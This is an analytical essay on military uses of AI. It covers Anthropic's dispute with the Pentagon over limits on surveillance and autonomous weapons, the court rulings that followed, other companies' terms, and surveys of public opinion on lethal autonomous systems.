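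He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought the best current AI was not reliable enough to run them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. If that work succeeded, much of his objection would disappear.

Anthropic treated surveillance of citizens as something a democracy should not do, and autonomous killing as something nobody could yet do safely. One would expect the reverse from someone who thought letting machines make lethal decisions was uniquely wrong. Both limits could be right, but the dispute is poor evidence that AI companies see machine killing as different in kind.

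Neither limit covered recommending targets. Anthropic drew its line between cases B and C, so the military's use of Claude within Maven during the war with Iran did not cross it.

The limit on weapons would also be hard to apply consistently. A large language model is too big to run on a cheap drone, but it can write the drone's software, as the Russian freelancers' project showed. A rule against using Claude "in" an autonomous weapon might not clearly cover an engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in the steering code.

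### The Pentagon's case, and the courts

A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, accepting Anthropic's limits would have changed little in practice. The dispute was largely about who had the right to set those limits.

The Pentagon had a good argument on that point, which was that voters can remove a president whose military policy they dislike but not a company's chief executive. Relying on a supplier's limits could also be dangerous in combat, particularly when "fully autonomous" has no agreed definition. Suppose a ship's crew used Claude in software that helps shoot down missiles. If Anthropic's lawyers decided that this was an autonomous weapon and the navy's lawyers disagreed, the crew would need the dispute settled before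 an attack.

Anthropic could reply that refusing to sell its AI for one purpose did not give it control over the military, since the Pentagon could buy AI from its competitors. The Pentagon could also have ended the contract without restricting what other contractors used. "All lawful purposes" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them.

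American courts have reached different conclusions about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, finding that the department had enough reason to see continued reliance on Claude as a national security risk. The rulings do not directly contradict each other, because each court considered a different one of the two legal powers the Pentagon had relied on.

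In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The judges are interpreting laws about suppliers, so their decision will not settle whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

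### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic's talks collapsed. It said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract wording it published was more permissive. It allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and barred using them to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause by itself may exclude very little, because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

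OpenAI also relied on a technical barrier. Its models would run only in data centres, so nobody could load them onto a drone. This would work well against case C, where the drone has no radio link and so could not reach a data centre, but would do nothing about case B, where an officer uses a connected computer.

Other companies have moved away from limits. After protests over Project Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses of its AI.

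A company's limit on military use of its models will rarely prevent a government from building a weapon unless the company has much better technology or its competitors adopt the same limit. Suppose four companies sell equally good models and three accept the Pentagon's terms. If the fourth refuses, it loses the contract, but the military loses almost nothing. The limit can still express a moral position, and it may keep the company's own engineers from resigning.

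### What the public accepts

Many Americans accept police facial recognition without much enthusiasm. In a November 2021 poll, the Pew Research Center asked roughly 10,000 US adults whether widespread police use would be good for society; 46% said yes, 27% said no and 27% were unsure. Opinions may have changed since then.

The best recent evidence on public opinion about military uses of AI comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

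| | AI supports a decision | AI advises during an operation | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

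In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses on average, and the system that destroyed enemy units by itself was the least popular of the six. Support also fell more between the second and third columns for the lethal uses than for the others. People were therefore more uneasy about killing and automation together than their dislike of each alone would explain, which fits the earlier example of the unstaffed turnstile.

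But most of them did not reject even the combination outright. Jungherr and colleagues describe the UK's average of 3.89 for the autonomous lethal system as the only one below the midpoint. They give the midpoint as 3.5, which would put the UK above it, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. By that measure, British respondents leaned slightly against the system, while those in the other eight countries were neutral or leaned slightly in favour.

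An average near 4 doesn't show how many people consider the weapon completely unacceptable. The average would be 4 if everyone answered 4, but also if half answered 1 (completely unacceptable) and half answered 7. The share of people who chose 1 would be a better guide to how many see a moral boundary.

The wording probably made the autonomous system sound more acceptable than many real ones. The question described it as a "defense system" that destroyed "enemy units", which could mean vehicles, so a respondent might have pictured something like Iron Dome. Respondents might have given a lower score to a drone that searches a town and kills people it classifies as fighters. But this was the only one of the six descriptions that mentioned destroying anything, so some of the drop in support may have come from that word rather than from the absence of a human.

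### Moral objections and conditional ones

Jungherr and colleagues also tested how strongly principled opposition predicted people's support for military AI, after allowing for other attitudes. They measured this opposition with three statements, including one that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. They used standardised coefficients, where a value near zero means almost no link and a negative value means that people with more of the attitude gave lower ratings.

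| What they tried to predict | Coefficient for principled opposition | Coefficient for seeing benefits in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of all six uses | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Rating of the autonomous lethal system | −0.17 | 0.74 |

The first row shows only a weak link between moral principles and public opinion, but it averages all six uses of AI. Someone who thinks machines should never decide to kill has no reason to object when AI is used to find supply routes or suggest how to evacuate a village. When Jungherr and colleagues looked at the autonomous lethal system alone, the link was about eight times as strong. They had not planned this second analysis before collecting the data, so it deserves a little less confidence, but the result makes sense. They also think the link would probably be stronger for an offensive weapon.

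Even then, the strongest predictor was whether people thought AI would benefit society, for example by helping the economy grow. This is a strange basis for deciding whether a machine may kill someone, and it suggests that many people have no settled view on autonomous weapons and rely on their general feeling about AI. If so, opinion could change quickly after a widely reported accident, or after a war in which the weapons protected their own country's soldiers.

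People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military uses, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some respondents fear AI because it is powerful and therefore want their own country to have it. The link may also arise because some people choose high numbers for almost any survey question, which would make them appear both worried about AI and supportive of its military use. This habit could also make principled opposition seem to reduce support less than it does, since these people would agree with the moral statements and then rate the weapons highly too.

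The survey also left out countries where people have the most reason to think about these weapons, including Ukraine, Russia and Israel. A Ukrainian living near the front might object to autonomous drones more strongly than someone in Spain, or might want Ukraine to have thousands of them.

Other studies confirm that opponents have different reasons. In an Ipsos poll conducted in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2020, about three in five people opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Around two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half worried that nobody would be accountable. People could choose more than one reason, so the poll does not show which would have been enough by itself. According to Jungherr and colleagues, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that some opposition reflects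 a moral conviction about removing humans from such decisions, while some depends on how well people expect the weapons to work.

Survey respondents who agree that machines should never decide to kill may still be thinking of machines that make mistakes. Researchers could test this by asking them whether they would still object if the weapon killed half as many civilians as human soldiers would. For those who changed their minds, the objection depended on how many civilians the weapon would kill. Researchers could then ask the rest about a weapon that killed a tenth as many, to see how many people still objected when the weapon would save more lives.
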